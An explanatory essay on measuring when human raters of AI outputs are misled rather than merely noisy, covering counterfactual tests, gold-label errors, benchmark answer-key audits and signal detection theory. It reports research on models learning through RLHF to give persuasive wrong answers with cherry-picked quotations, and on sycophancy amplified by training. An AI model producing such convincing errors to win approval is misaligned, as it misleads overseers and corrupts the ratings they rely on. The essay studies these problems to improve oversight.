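# Separating misleading outputs from ordinary evaluator noise in human-judging experiments

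## What does it mean for a rater to be misled?

Companies pay people to compare chatbot replies, and researchers ask people to judge whether an AI system's program runs correctly or its argument holds. These raters sometimes accept work that is wrong. Some of their errors are ordinary noise, the kind anyone makes when hurried or tired, and others happen because the wrong answer was convincing. Both kinds appear in the results as a wrong answer marked "correct", but they have different consequences for anyone who relies on the ratings.

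### One wrong answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to check a language model's answer to a question about a long story. One question asked whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. They are robots, but the model's answer was an alien race. The answer came with a paragraph arguing that the Belphins come from another solar system, breathe different air and have a different physiology, with quotations from the story that seemed to support this. The person checking had the story on the same screen and accepted the answer, commenting that the argument "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct."

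Several things could have happened in those three minutes. The checker may have meant to reject the answer and pressed the wrong button. They may have run short of time and guessed, and with two options a guess is wrong half the time. They may never have reached the passage in the story that settles the question. They may be someone who agrees with most of what a machine tells them. Or the argument may have persuaded them because the quotations looked like proof. The written comment favors this last explanation but does not prove it, because people who guess can still write down a reason afterwards.

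### The basic terms

A *rater* is a person who judges an *output*, which may be an answer, argument, program or proof. The *gold label* is the reference verdict on whether the output is correct. It must come from a source other than the raters under test. For the Belphins question, it came from people who read the story with no time limit. A *false positive* is a wrong output that a rater accepts as correct, and a *false negative* is a correct output that a rater rejects. The experimenter decides what counts as accepting. Wen and colleagues asked for confidence on a five-step scale and counted anything above 50% as acceptance, so a wrong answer that a rater marked "not sure" was not a false positive.

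*Noise* is error that varies by chance between raters or occasions and does not depend on the content of the output. A rater is *misled* when they accept a wrong output because of something in it.

Persuasiveness alone is not a fault, since a correct answer can be persuasive too. *JANUS* (2026), a study of slanted AI-written messages, separated persuasive from misleading by asking human annotators two questions about each pair of messages: which would make a reasonable recipient more likely to do what the sending institution wanted, and which left a more favorable impression than the full evidence justified. The annotators had all the evidence and were told not to call a message misleading merely because it was persuasive. Their answers to the second question describe the text, but a rater is misled only if the text actually fools that rater, and a slanted text may well fool no one.

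### The counterfactual test

The word "because" in the definition of misled calls for a test. A rater was misled if the same rater would have rejected or doubted the answer had the output lacked its convincing features. The question, the answer, the gold label and the time limit all stay as they were. For the Belphins answer, the test is to imagine the same rater looking at "an alien race" without the quotations. The explanations then come apart:

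| Why the rater accepted | Without the quotations, the same rater... | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | would be just as likely to press the wrong button | Noise |
| Guess | would guess again | Noise |
| Missing knowledge | would still not know, and would follow a hunch | Noise if hunches differ between raters; a shared error if they agree |
| Habit of agreeing | would still accept | A steady error, but the rater was not misled |
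| Persuasive argument | would reject or doubt the answer | The rater was misled |

Some rater errors are therefore neither noise nor the result of being misled. A rater who accepts nearly everything makes errors that are far from random, but the content of the outputs doesn't cause them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress or distress during long rating work could also push many raters' judgments in the same direction, though this has yet to be tested. Showing that errors are not random is thus not enough to show that the outputs misled anyone.

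The Belphins question comes close to providing the comparison the test requires. An earlier version of the same model had also answered "an alien race", but its argument rested on a quotation about how happy everybody was. A rater rejected that answer, objecting that the quoted text "does not support that the Belphins are not robots." So raters accepted the wrong answer with one argument and rejected it with another. This is suggestive, but it falls short of the test in two ways. No rater saw a question twice, so the two verdicts came from different people, who may differ in how careful they are. The irrelevant quotation may also have made the rater suspicious, and a rater who saw only "an alien race" might have accepted it.

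Because of the second problem, an experimenter has to specify what the convincing output is compared with. Comparing it with a bare answer measures the effect of the whole argument. Comparing it with a clumsier argument combines the effect of the good argument with the suspicion that the clumsy one arouses. Comparing it with a version that lacks a single feature, such as the quotations, measures only the effect of that feature, because the rest of the argument is still there.

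The first problem has no solution for a single person. Nobody can judge the same output for the first time twice. Experimenters can instead divide raters at random, show one group the wrong answer with the convincing argument and the other group the same answer without it, and compare. If p₁ is the share who accept in the first group and p₀ the share who accept in the second, then

p₁ − p₀ = (share won over by the argument) − (share put off by it).

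Suppose 60 of 100 raters accept the answer with the argument and 45 of 100 accept it without. The argument then accounts for about 15 extra acceptances per hundred. It may have persuaded more people than that if it also made a few others suspicious. Slips and guesses occur in both groups, so they can create a gap only by chance. These totals don't show which of the 60 were misled, and most of them might have accepted the answer anyway.

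*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses this kind of design, with AI models in place of human raters. The experimenters held the candidate answers and their correctness fixed and varied only the accompanying explanations.

The test does not require the argument to be the only cause of the error. The rater of the Belphins answer might have avoided the error with an hour to read the story, or with a better memory for detail. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) attributes accepted errors jointly to a plausible answer and the shortcuts of an overloaded reader, who skims, looks for keywords and fills in gaps the model left. This is compatible with the counterfactual test. If the rater would have doubted the answer without the quotations, the quotations misled the rater, even though they worked only because the rater was in a hurry. A result is therefore established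 only for the conditions of the experiment, since an argument that misleads people who have three minutes may mislead nobody who has thirty.

### Why intentions do not matter

The test concerns the output and the rater's response, not what the model was trying to do or whether a model can try to do anything. Wen and colleagues call the behavior they study "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it.

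A model can learn to produce convincing errors without aiming to deceive. If training rewards outputs that people approve of, it discourages the errors they notice but not the ones they miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI systems that do safety research in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They assume that the systems are not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal), and still expect the remaining mistakes to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Conversely, a model instructed to deceive can do so so clumsily that every rater sees through it.

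### What ratings are for

The distinction matters because developers use human ratings both to train models and to measure them. The best-known way to train on these ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and train a reward model to predict which output people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

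RLHF is now one stage of a longer process that also includes training on tasks where a program can check the answer. Developers still rely on people where no such check exists. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers who help improve its models.

Wen and colleagues point to a central gap in this process between the correct outputs developers want and the approval they can collect from individual people with limited time. Developers usually train on a cheap automatic imitation of that approval, and any weakness in the raters can pass into the imitation.

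Noise does limited damage when a reward model is trained on human comparisons. Suppose that raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one and, when they make no slips, prefer the correct one 90% of the time. If they press the wrong button in one comparison out of five, whatever the answers contain, the correct answer still wins 74% of comparisons. The preference is weaker but still favors the correct answer, and developers can measure it as precisely as they like by collecting more ratings. Now suppose that the wrong answer contains an invented quotation that leads 60% of raters to prefer it. More ratings will only confirm the 60%, and the reward model will learn to score the wrong answer higher. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes that asking people the same question more often deals with random error, but that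 dealing with a systematic error requires asking them a different question.

Training can then make the problem grow. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed this mathematically for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but their formula applies to any trait of an output that one can put a number on. Call the trait g, the reward r and the strength of training β. When β is small,

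change in the average of g ≈ β × Cov(g, r),

where Cov is the covariance across the outputs that the model produced before this training, a measure of how far the trait and the reward rise and fall together. If outputs with invented quotations tend to earn higher rewards, training makes invented quotations more common. Random slips by raters create no lasting link of this kind. The analysis assumes unlimited preference data, however, and in a small dataset chance alone could produce a link for the model to pick up.

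A consistent weakness is harmful only if the model can exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect checkers in training, concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise when a model cannot gain reward from them. The direction of the error also matters, because a false negative withholds reward from good work, while a false positive rewards bad work.

Measurement has the same weakness. If raters approve more outputs after training than before, we cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether the outputs have improved or have only become harder to fault. Wen and colleagues observe that developers who read a few examples themselves may not notice the problem, because they can be misled too.

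### Debate and consultancy

In the Belphins task, the rater reads one finished argument. Other experiments let the rater hear from advisers and question them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the first of these set-ups, debate. Two AI systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making statements until a human decides which has won. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

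Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using stories and two-option questions from the same collection as the Belphins question. Their raters could not read the story. Two debaters who had read it argued, one for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. They wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns, with up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. After each round the rater gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or accepted a small penalty to hear more.

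In *consultancy*, the comparison condition, the rater hears a single adviser, whom the experimenters assign to the wrong answer half the time. The adviser gets twice the space to keep the amount of argument equal. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person has to judge a single unreliable expert's claims with nobody there to object.

Errors need to be counted differently in consultancies and debates. In a consultancy, a rater who believes an adviser arguing for the wrong answer commits a false positive, and one who disbelieves an adviser arguing for the right answer commits a false negative, so an experimenter can count each kind. In a debate, the rater chooses between two answers, so every mistake involves both accepting the wrong answer and rejecting the right one. A rater who always sides with the adviser will be right in half of all consultancies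 without weighing the arguments. In a debate, the rater can't follow this habit because the two advisers disagree.

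## How do we know which answers are wrong?

Researchers can count false positives only if somebody has established which outputs are wrong. This was easy for the Belphins question, because anyone with time to read the story can check the answer. In harder tasks the gold label is itself a judgment and may be mistaken. When it is, a rater who accepts a correct answer is counted as accepting a wrong one. If this happens often, researchers can conclude that the outputs misled people who were in fact right.

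### What a gold label requires

A gold label has to be independent of the raters. If their majority vote set it, any error that most of them shared would count as correct. If a model sets it, the label may repeat the mistakes of the model being judged. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a collection of 54 software directories scored for code quality. Senior engineers scored 15, and a model tuned to match the engineers scored the other 39. Wahi points out that most of these labels therefore measure agreement with a model.

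The person who sets the label, the *labeler*, also needs an advantage over the raters, such as more time, more knowledge or access to a text that the raters can't see. Without one, a disagreement between labeler and rater doesn't show which of them is wrong. Expertise does not guarantee this advantage. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that subject experts around the world wrote to test AI models. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check its accuracy fully. A rater who spends an hour on such a question may have examined it more carefully than the reviewer did.

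Labelers should not know which experimental group an output comes from or how the raters judged it. Someone who expects a newly trained model to be deceptive will search its outputs harder for faults and will probably find more. *AtomCite* (2026), which tests software for checking whether a cited page supports a claim, shows how to withhold this information. Its two annotators worked independently, each going through the items in a separately shuffled order. They saw only the claim and an image of the page, not the existing labels or the software's verdicts.

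Some items have no single right answer, and the experimenter needs a rule for them before the results come in. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found a question on metal fatigue in Humanity's Last Exam whose answer depends on an assumed maximum number of load cycles. The official answer assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model that assumes one million is marked wrong regardless of how well it reasons. *AtomCite* excluded claims on which its annotators gave mixed verdicts. Excluding such items avoids ambiguous labels but also removes many of the hard cases, so the results hold only for questions with clear answers.

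The experimenter should report how often the labels are wrong, or at least how often independent labelers agree. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists label AI-written solutions to physics questions, while two AI models debated the same solutions to produce a separate set of labels. For the solutions that both sets covered, the labels matched 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 79.3% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error. When both sets marked a first faulty step, it was the same step about half the time. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

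These figures suggest that labeling an answer as wrong is much more reliable than labeling an argument as wrong, and an experiment has to specify which label it uses. In the final set of 237 solutions, 24 reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Accepting one of these is a false positive if the rater was asked to judge the argument, but not an error if the rater was asked to judge the answer.

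### Where labels come from

Six sources supply most gold labels, and each has its own way of failing:

| Source | What supports the label | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs | The program's actual behavior | They reject working programs that differ from the expected one, or miss faults on inputs nobody tried |
| Untimed panel | The raters' task without the hurry | Extra time does not supply missing knowledge, and the panel may share a misreading |
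| Domain experts | Knowledge that raters lack | Slips, outdated facts and unstated conventions |
| Known solution | An answer worked out before the outputs existed | The solution contains an error, or the output gives the right answer in another form |
| Inserted flaw | The experimenter's record of the change | The change does no harm, or the original was already wrong |
| Machine-checked proof | Software that checks every step | The formal statement does not match the question |

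Unit tests have a poor record of identifying wrong programs, though they look like the most objective of these sources. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew the company's support for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that human reviewers had already screened. According to Useful Machines' summary of the audit, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found material faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected programs that worked. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of that set's tasks are broken. The Decoder attributes the faults to the tasks' origin in real software projects, which left them too strict, too vague or misleading. In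 an experiment with raters, a test that is too strict would label a working program wrong, and a rater who approved it would seem to have been misled.

A grader can mark a correct output wrong even when the reference answer is correct, if it compares the two unreliably. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review answers that automatic graders had marked wrong. In one question from a set called PHYBench, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grading program compared their written form and gave no credit. Such grading mistakes accounted for 40 of the 56 PHYBench rejections the physicists examined.

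A label can also become wrong after a competent person sets it. In Wahi's work on commercial contracts, professional reviewers decided which clauses broke the rules, but the software that loaded their decisions reversed some of them. Wahi reports that one corrupted label led an automated optimizer to delete correct compliance rules from a model's instructions, because deleting them improved the match with the label.

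Inserting flaws gives the experimenter more control, because the experimenter knows exactly what changed. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested labels of this kind on 200 cases, half expected to be valid and half invalid. Annotators judged the cases without seeing the labels and, after resolving their disagreements, agreed with 98% of the labels. In *MisleadQA* (2026), a set of questions paired with misleading texts, 149 of 150 sampled items passed a human audit. The audit assumed that the facts in the source material were correct, so it shows that the texts followed the intended design but not that the reference answers are true.

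### How bad labels distort the false-positive rate

Suppose that a share e of the outputs labeled wrong are in fact right. Let FPR be the rate at which raters accept wrong outputs and TPR the rate at which they accept correct ones. The false-positive rate that the experimenter observes is a mixture of the two:

observed rate = (1 − e) × FPR + e × TPR.

If 1,000 outputs are labeled wrong and 10% of those labels are mistaken (e = 0.10), then 900 of the outputs are wrong and 100 are right. Raters who accept 30% of wrong outputs (FPR = 0.30) and 90% of right ones (TPR = 0.90) will accept 270 of the 900 and 90 of the 100. The experimenter counts all 360 acceptances as errors, although a quarter of them are correct judgments, and reports a false-positive rate of 36% instead of the true 30%.

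An experimenter who has estimated e by checking a sample of labels can reverse the calculation:

FPR = (observed rate − e × TPR) / (1 − e).

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) solves the same kind of equation for a different unknown. If we know how often a person accepts correct and incorrect answers, we can work out what share of a set of answers is correct. Applied to the outputs labeled wrong, this gives

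e = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.36 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.10.

An experimenter could therefore measure the raters on items with reliable labels and use the result to estimate how many of the doubtful labels are wrong. The method fails if raters accept right and wrong answers equally often, because the estimate divides by the difference between those two rates. It also assumes that raters treat mislabeled outputs like any other correct output, but a right answer that looked wrong to an expert may look wrong to them too.

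Labels can also err in the other direction. If a share f of the outputs labeled right are in fact wrong, the observed acceptance rate for correct outputs falls. The gap between the two observed rates becomes

observed gap = (1 − e − f) × (TPR − FPR).

If e and f are both 0.10, a true gap of 60 percentage points shrinks to 48, so raters seem worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they are.

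The distortion matters most when an experiment compares two models. Suppose raters have an FPR of 0.30 and a TPR of 0.90 on both models' outputs, but e is 0.05 for the first model and 0.15 for the second. The observed false-positive rates are then 33% and 39%. The second model appears to mislead people more, but the whole difference comes from labeling errors.

Such a difference can arise with a single answer key because one model is better than the other. Suppose 40 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, and neither model gives those wrong answers. A model that is right 60% of the time has 424 answers marked wrong, and 24 of these (6%) are really right. A model that is right 95% of the time has 88 answers marked wrong, and 38 of these (43%) are really right. The better model makes fewer real errors, so mistakes in the key account for a larger share of its answers marked wrong.

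### Why the most convincing errors need checking first

Label errors are concentrated among the outputs labeled wrong that every rater accepted, which is where an experimenter would naturally look for misleading ones. Suppose that three raters judge each of the 1,000 outputs independently, with the same rates as before. The chance that all three accept a wrong output is 0.30³, or 2.7%, which gives about 24 of the 900 wrong outputs. For a right output the chance is 0.90³, or 72.9%, which gives about 73 of the 100. Of the roughly 97 outputs that all three accept, about 73, or 75%, are therefore label errors.

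Each additional acceptance multiplies the odds of a label error by TPR/FPR, which is 3 in this example. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 3 to 1 after three acceptances and reach 27 to 1 after five. Even if only 2% of the labels were wrong, label errors would still make up 36% of the outputs accepted by all of three judges.

The calculation assumes that raters err independently, and a misleading output breaks this assumption because it fools many people at once. In the extreme case, 270 of the wrong outputs fool everybody and the other 630 fool nobody. The false-positive rate is still 30%, but label errors now make up only 21% of the outputs that all three raters accept. An experimenter who sees only the totals can't tell this case from the one where raters err independently. Unanimous acceptance is therefore a reason to re-check the label, but it isn't in itself evidence that the label is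 wrong.

Tests of AI models show how widely the share can vary. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. In each pair, one proposal describes an experiment from a published machine-learning paper, and the other is a copy with a methodological flaw inserted. The median edit changed only 2% of the text. Models had to pick the sounder proposal, and they got credit only if they picked it in both presentation orders.

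People with graduate-level training in machine learning then checked 210 pairs. They first chose the sounder proposal without knowing which was the original. The experimenters then revealed the original and the intended flaw, and the validators decided whether the flaw was real and consequential. The validators judged 52 of the 79 pairs that all three of the strongest models got wrong to be valid (66%). They judged 82 of the 88 pairs that at least two of those models got right to be valid (93%).

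In most of the 27 rejected pairs, the validators agreed that the edit changed the method but did not think it was clearly harmful. They saw the change as a legitimate alternative, a trade-off, a concern too minor to matter, or a problem only under assumptions that the proposal did not state. A smaller number of pairs lacked necessary context or described the flaw badly. Many of the rejected pairs therefore had no clear right answer, so a rejection does not by itself show that the models were right.

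Ebadian and colleagues deliberately included many difficult pairs in the sample. After correcting for this, they estimate that 86% of the whole collection is valid (95% interval: 81% to 91%). The true figure could be somewhat lower, because only one person validated each pair and that person knew the intended flaw when giving the final verdict.

Other audits have examined items on which models disagreed with the label. *AtomCite* audited labels that an automatic procedure had assigned to naturally occurring citation errors. When its most accurate checker disagreed with a label, the label was wrong 72.9% of the time, compared with 2.3% when only weaker checkers disagreed. Before the audit, a crude method that raised false alarms on nearly half of the properly supported claims looked better than the more accurate one, because its false alarms happened to match the wrong labels.

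*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found a very different pattern in tests of cybersecurity knowledge. It flagged questions on which at least half of the models agreed on an answer other than the official one, and a model with a search tool then compared both answers with authoritative sources. The official answer was wrong in only 23.8% of these cases. In 65.4% it was right, and the models had shared a mistake.

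| Items that auditors checked | Share with a faulty label or question |
|---|---|
| Physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that one model failed in every attempt (Ansari and colleagues) | 86 of 98 (88%) |
| Citation labels that the most accurate checker disputed (*AtomCite*) | 72.9% |
| Proposal pairs that all three top models missed (Ebadian and colleagues) | 27 of 79 (34%) |
| Cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models agreed against the official answer (*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*) | 23.8% |

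These audits involved models, and human raters may share fewer mistakes or different ones. Still, a range from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths is too wide for any rule of thumb, so someone has to look at the items.

### What audits of expert-written questions found

Humanity's Last Exam has had its answers checked more than most collections, and it shows how often expert labels can be wrong. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions by the research organization FutureHouse. Using an AI research agent and independent experts, FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

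Ríos links the high error rate to the exam organizers' decision to keep only questions that leading models failed. This selects for wrong answer keys. Suppose that experts submit 100 questions, five of them with wrong official answers, and that models can solve 80% of the other 95. The filter removes 76 good questions and keeps 19, but it also keeps all five bad ones, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. The filter alone raises the error rate from 5% to 21%. A researcher who collects outputs that "even experts get wrong" applies the same kind of filter.

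In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged and revising 1,143. They classed the other 689 as uncertain because settling them would have required unusual assumptions, outside authorities or expertise that the reviewers lacked. There were fewer wrong answers than revisions, since some revisions corrected only the explanation for a correct answer. Even so, on text-only questions where the reviewers had changed the problem or its answer, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the revision.

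Two groups of physicists found quite different error rates in the physics questions. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 (16%) had an official answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Ansari and colleagues started with 202 questions, examined the 98 that the model GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and found 86 of them faulty. That is 43% of the 202, even if all the unexamined questions were sound.

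Different treatment of ambiguous questions probably explains much of the gap. Ansari and colleagues count a question as faulty if it omits an assumption needed to fix the answer, whereas the 16 cases include only wrong answers. Yeadon and colleagues dropped another 11 questions during labeling, some because they were ill-posed or had several defensible answers. They had also selected questions that had exact answers and required several steps of reasoning, and these may have been cleaner to begin with. The error rate of a set of labels depends heavily on the rule for ambiguous items, so it is hard to interpret when that rule isn't reported.

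### When the output misleads the labeler

Careless labels make raters look worse than they are, but a labeler who reads the same output as the raters and believes it makes them look better. Suppose that raters accept 30 of 100 wrong outputs, and that an expert labeler also believes 20 of those 30. The expert labels these 20, the most convincing errors, "right", so accepting them counts as good judgment. Raters accept only 10 of the 80 outputs still labeled "wrong", so the observed false-positive rate is 12.5% instead of 30%.

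This is a serious risk when outputs are at or beyond the limit of what experts can do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics. For work of this kind, no evaluator may have a clear advantage over the AI that produced the output.

A labeler who already knows a verdict may also find reasons to support it. Yeadon and colleagues demonstrated this with seven AI models that checked physics solutions for errors. When the experimenters told the models that a solution's wrong final answer was certified as correct, the share of these faulty solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with a true certificate and 39 points lower than with no reference answer. When a false certificate contradicted a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and in 82.9% of the newly flagged cases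 the model placed the supposed error at a step inside the reasoning. Human experts may resist such pressure better, but the result is a good reason to hide both the output's conclusion and any earlier verdict from labelers for as long as possible.

The simplest protection is to fix the label before anyone sees the outputs. Chandra and colleagues did this with 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the answers, which were numbers or number sequences that a model could not easily guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent with web search and programming tools, at first seemed to get several wrong. When the experimenters went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In all of these cases Astra's answer was correct, and its final score was 49 out of 50. After the final runs, an automated analysis also found two questions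 that did not fully specify their conventions, so the grading key had to allow more than one answer.

The output can't influence a label fixed in advance, but the label can still be wrong. It can also lack independence, since some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems. The method works only for questions with a definite answer, because nobody can label an argument or a computer program before it exists.

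Fixed labels contain errors, and experimenters need a way to correct them without favoring the result they hope for. The usual practice is to re-check outputs that were marked wrong. On four of their six collections, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which the model had failed every time. This kind of check misses every wrong answer that was marked right, so all the grades it corrects change in the model's favor. This matters little in *TheoPhysEval*, because two mistaken calculations will rarely produce the same long number. It matters far more for yes-or-no questions, or when an expert has judged an argument by reading it, because the flawed arguments the expert accepted are all among the outputs marked right.

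Re-checking in both directions takes more work, but it doesn't have to cover every output. An experimenter can re-check every unanimously accepted output and a random sample of the rest, including outputs labeled right, and then weight the results to represent the whole set. The 200-case audit in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* covered both directions by including one case expected to be valid and one expected to be invalid from each task. The experimenters also reported their original error rates without changing any label in response to the automatic verifier's decisions. *AtomCite* went further by setting a rule in advance for what would happen if too many labels failed. Too many did, with a discrepancy of 65.3% in one group of natural errors and 36.7% in another, and the results for these groups appear only together with the audit.

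Formal checking removes the labeler's judgment from most of the process. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so it rejects a fluent but invalid argument. It does not check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and someone who overlooks this may prove a different statement from the one they intended. A person still has to compare the statement with the question, though the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

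Formal methods are better at certifying right outputs than wrong ones. If an attempt to formalize an argument fails, the argument may be faulty, or the person or program may have lacked the skill. Labeling a claim wrong with the same certainty requires a counterexample or a proof of its negation. Many of the outputs that raters judge have no formal version. Ebadian and colleagues observe that some disputes over experimental design can't be settled on paper, and that the only way to find out which proposal is sounder may be to run both experiments and compare the results.

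## How do accepted errors differ from random errors?

An experimenter with reliable labels can count raters' errors, but the total doesn't show what caused them. Careless guessing, a readiness to agree with anything and a set of misleading outputs can all produce the same number of errors. These causes split the errors differently between correct and wrong outputs, so the experimenter has to count correct outputs that raters rejected separately from wrong outputs that they accepted.

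### Two groups with the same error rate

Suppose that two groups of raters judge the same 200 outputs, of which 100 are correct and 100 are wrong.

| | Accepts, of 100 correct outputs | Accepts, of 100 wrong outputs | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 30 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| Group B | 90 | 50 | 10 + 50 = 60 |

Both groups err on 30% of the items, so they appear equally good by overall error rate. But someone who looks only at the false positives would conclude that the wrong outputs misled Group B far more often.

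The overall error rate also depends on the mix of outputs the experimenter chooses, even when the raters behave identically. If 150 of the 200 outputs were wrong, Group A would still err on 30%, but Group B would err on 40%. If only 50 were wrong, Group B would err on 20%.

The 30% also doesn't show how much of the error is random. Group A's results could come from raters who know the answer for 40 of every 100 items and flip a coin for the other 60. They would accept 70 of every 100 correct outputs (40 + 30) and 30 of every 100 wrong ones. The same results could come from careful raters who are misled by the same 30 wrong outputs every time and distrust the same 30 correct ones. Only item-level results can distinguish these two cases. The two acceptance rates can, however, separate a rater's skill at judging correctness from a general willingness to accept outputs.

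### Sensitivity and the acceptance threshold

Psychologists make this separation with signal detection theory, which they use for tasks such as hearing a faint tone or recognizing a face. The theory assumes that each output seems right to the rater to some degree. Correct outputs seem more right on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong outputs seem more right than some correct ones. The rater accepts every output that seems right enough to pass a threshold. A rater may therefore accept many wrong outputs because wrong and correct outputs seem alike (low sensitivity) or because the threshold is low (a lenient acceptance threshold).

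Two formulas turn the acceptance rates into measures of sensitivity (d′, read "d-prime") and threshold (c):

d′ = z(acceptance of correct) − z(acceptance of wrong)

c = −½ × [z(acceptance of correct) + z(acceptance of wrong)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A share of 50% gives a z of 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1.

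The formulas come from a model with two bell curves of equal width, one for the impressions that wrong outputs make and one for those that correct outputs make, with centers d′ apart. If the midpoint between the centers is zero, the wrong outputs center on −d′/2, the correct ones center on d′/2, and the threshold lies at c. The share of correct outputs above the threshold then has a z value of d′/2 − c, and the share of wrong outputs above it has a z value of −d′/2 − c. The first value minus the second is d′, and their sum is −2c.

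A d′ of 0 means the rater accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often. A c of 0 means the rater is neutral, a negative c means the rater is lenient, and a positive c means the rater is strict.

| | z, correct outputs | z, wrong outputs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.52 | −0.52 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Group B | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 | −0.64 |

Group B's higher false-positive rate therefore comes from leniency, not from being worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. If its raters used a neutral threshold with the same sensitivity, they would accept 74 of the correct outputs and 26 of the wrong ones, slightly better than Group A on both counts.

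It is less clear that Group B is more sensitive. If each group makes one independent judgment per output, the difference in d′ is 0.23 with a standard error of about 0.28, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in c is 0.64 with a standard error of about 0.14, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

The conclusion about leniency also holds in a simpler model without bell curves, in which raters either know the answer or guess. Both groups know 40% of the answers. When guessing, Group A's raters accept half of the items, and Group B's accept five out of six. The two groups therefore discriminate equally well, but Group B is more lenient.

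*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI systems and must notice inaccurate or unfair outputs. One benefit of the theory is that it doesn't treat leniency as a fault in itself. If 90% of outputs are correct, Group B errs on 14% of all outputs and Group A on 30%. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who decide whether to take an AI system's advice. When the system is more accurate than the person, taking more of its advice improves the person's decisions.

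### What the two measures leave open

Neither d′ nor c identifies misleading outputs. In the model, a convincing wrong output is one at the upper end of the bell curve for wrong outputs. It may be there because it contains an invented quotation or because the rater misread a line, and the formulas give the same result in both cases.

A change in c can also come from the outputs instead of the raters. Suppose a model learns to write more confidently, so that all its answers, right or wrong, seem better by the same amount. Raters who keep the same standards will accept more of both, and c will fall as if they had become more lenient. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* would have been vulnerable to this because they tended to treat the density of an answer and the number of its references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

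In the 200-output example, both groups judged the same outputs, so the style of the outputs can't explain the difference. When an experiment compares two models, their outputs can differ in style, and the lower c may then mean that the second model's wrong answers misled people. An experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by mixing both models' outputs in random order and hiding which model wrote each one. Raters then have little opportunity to apply a different standard to each model, so a difference in acceptance probably comes from the outputs.

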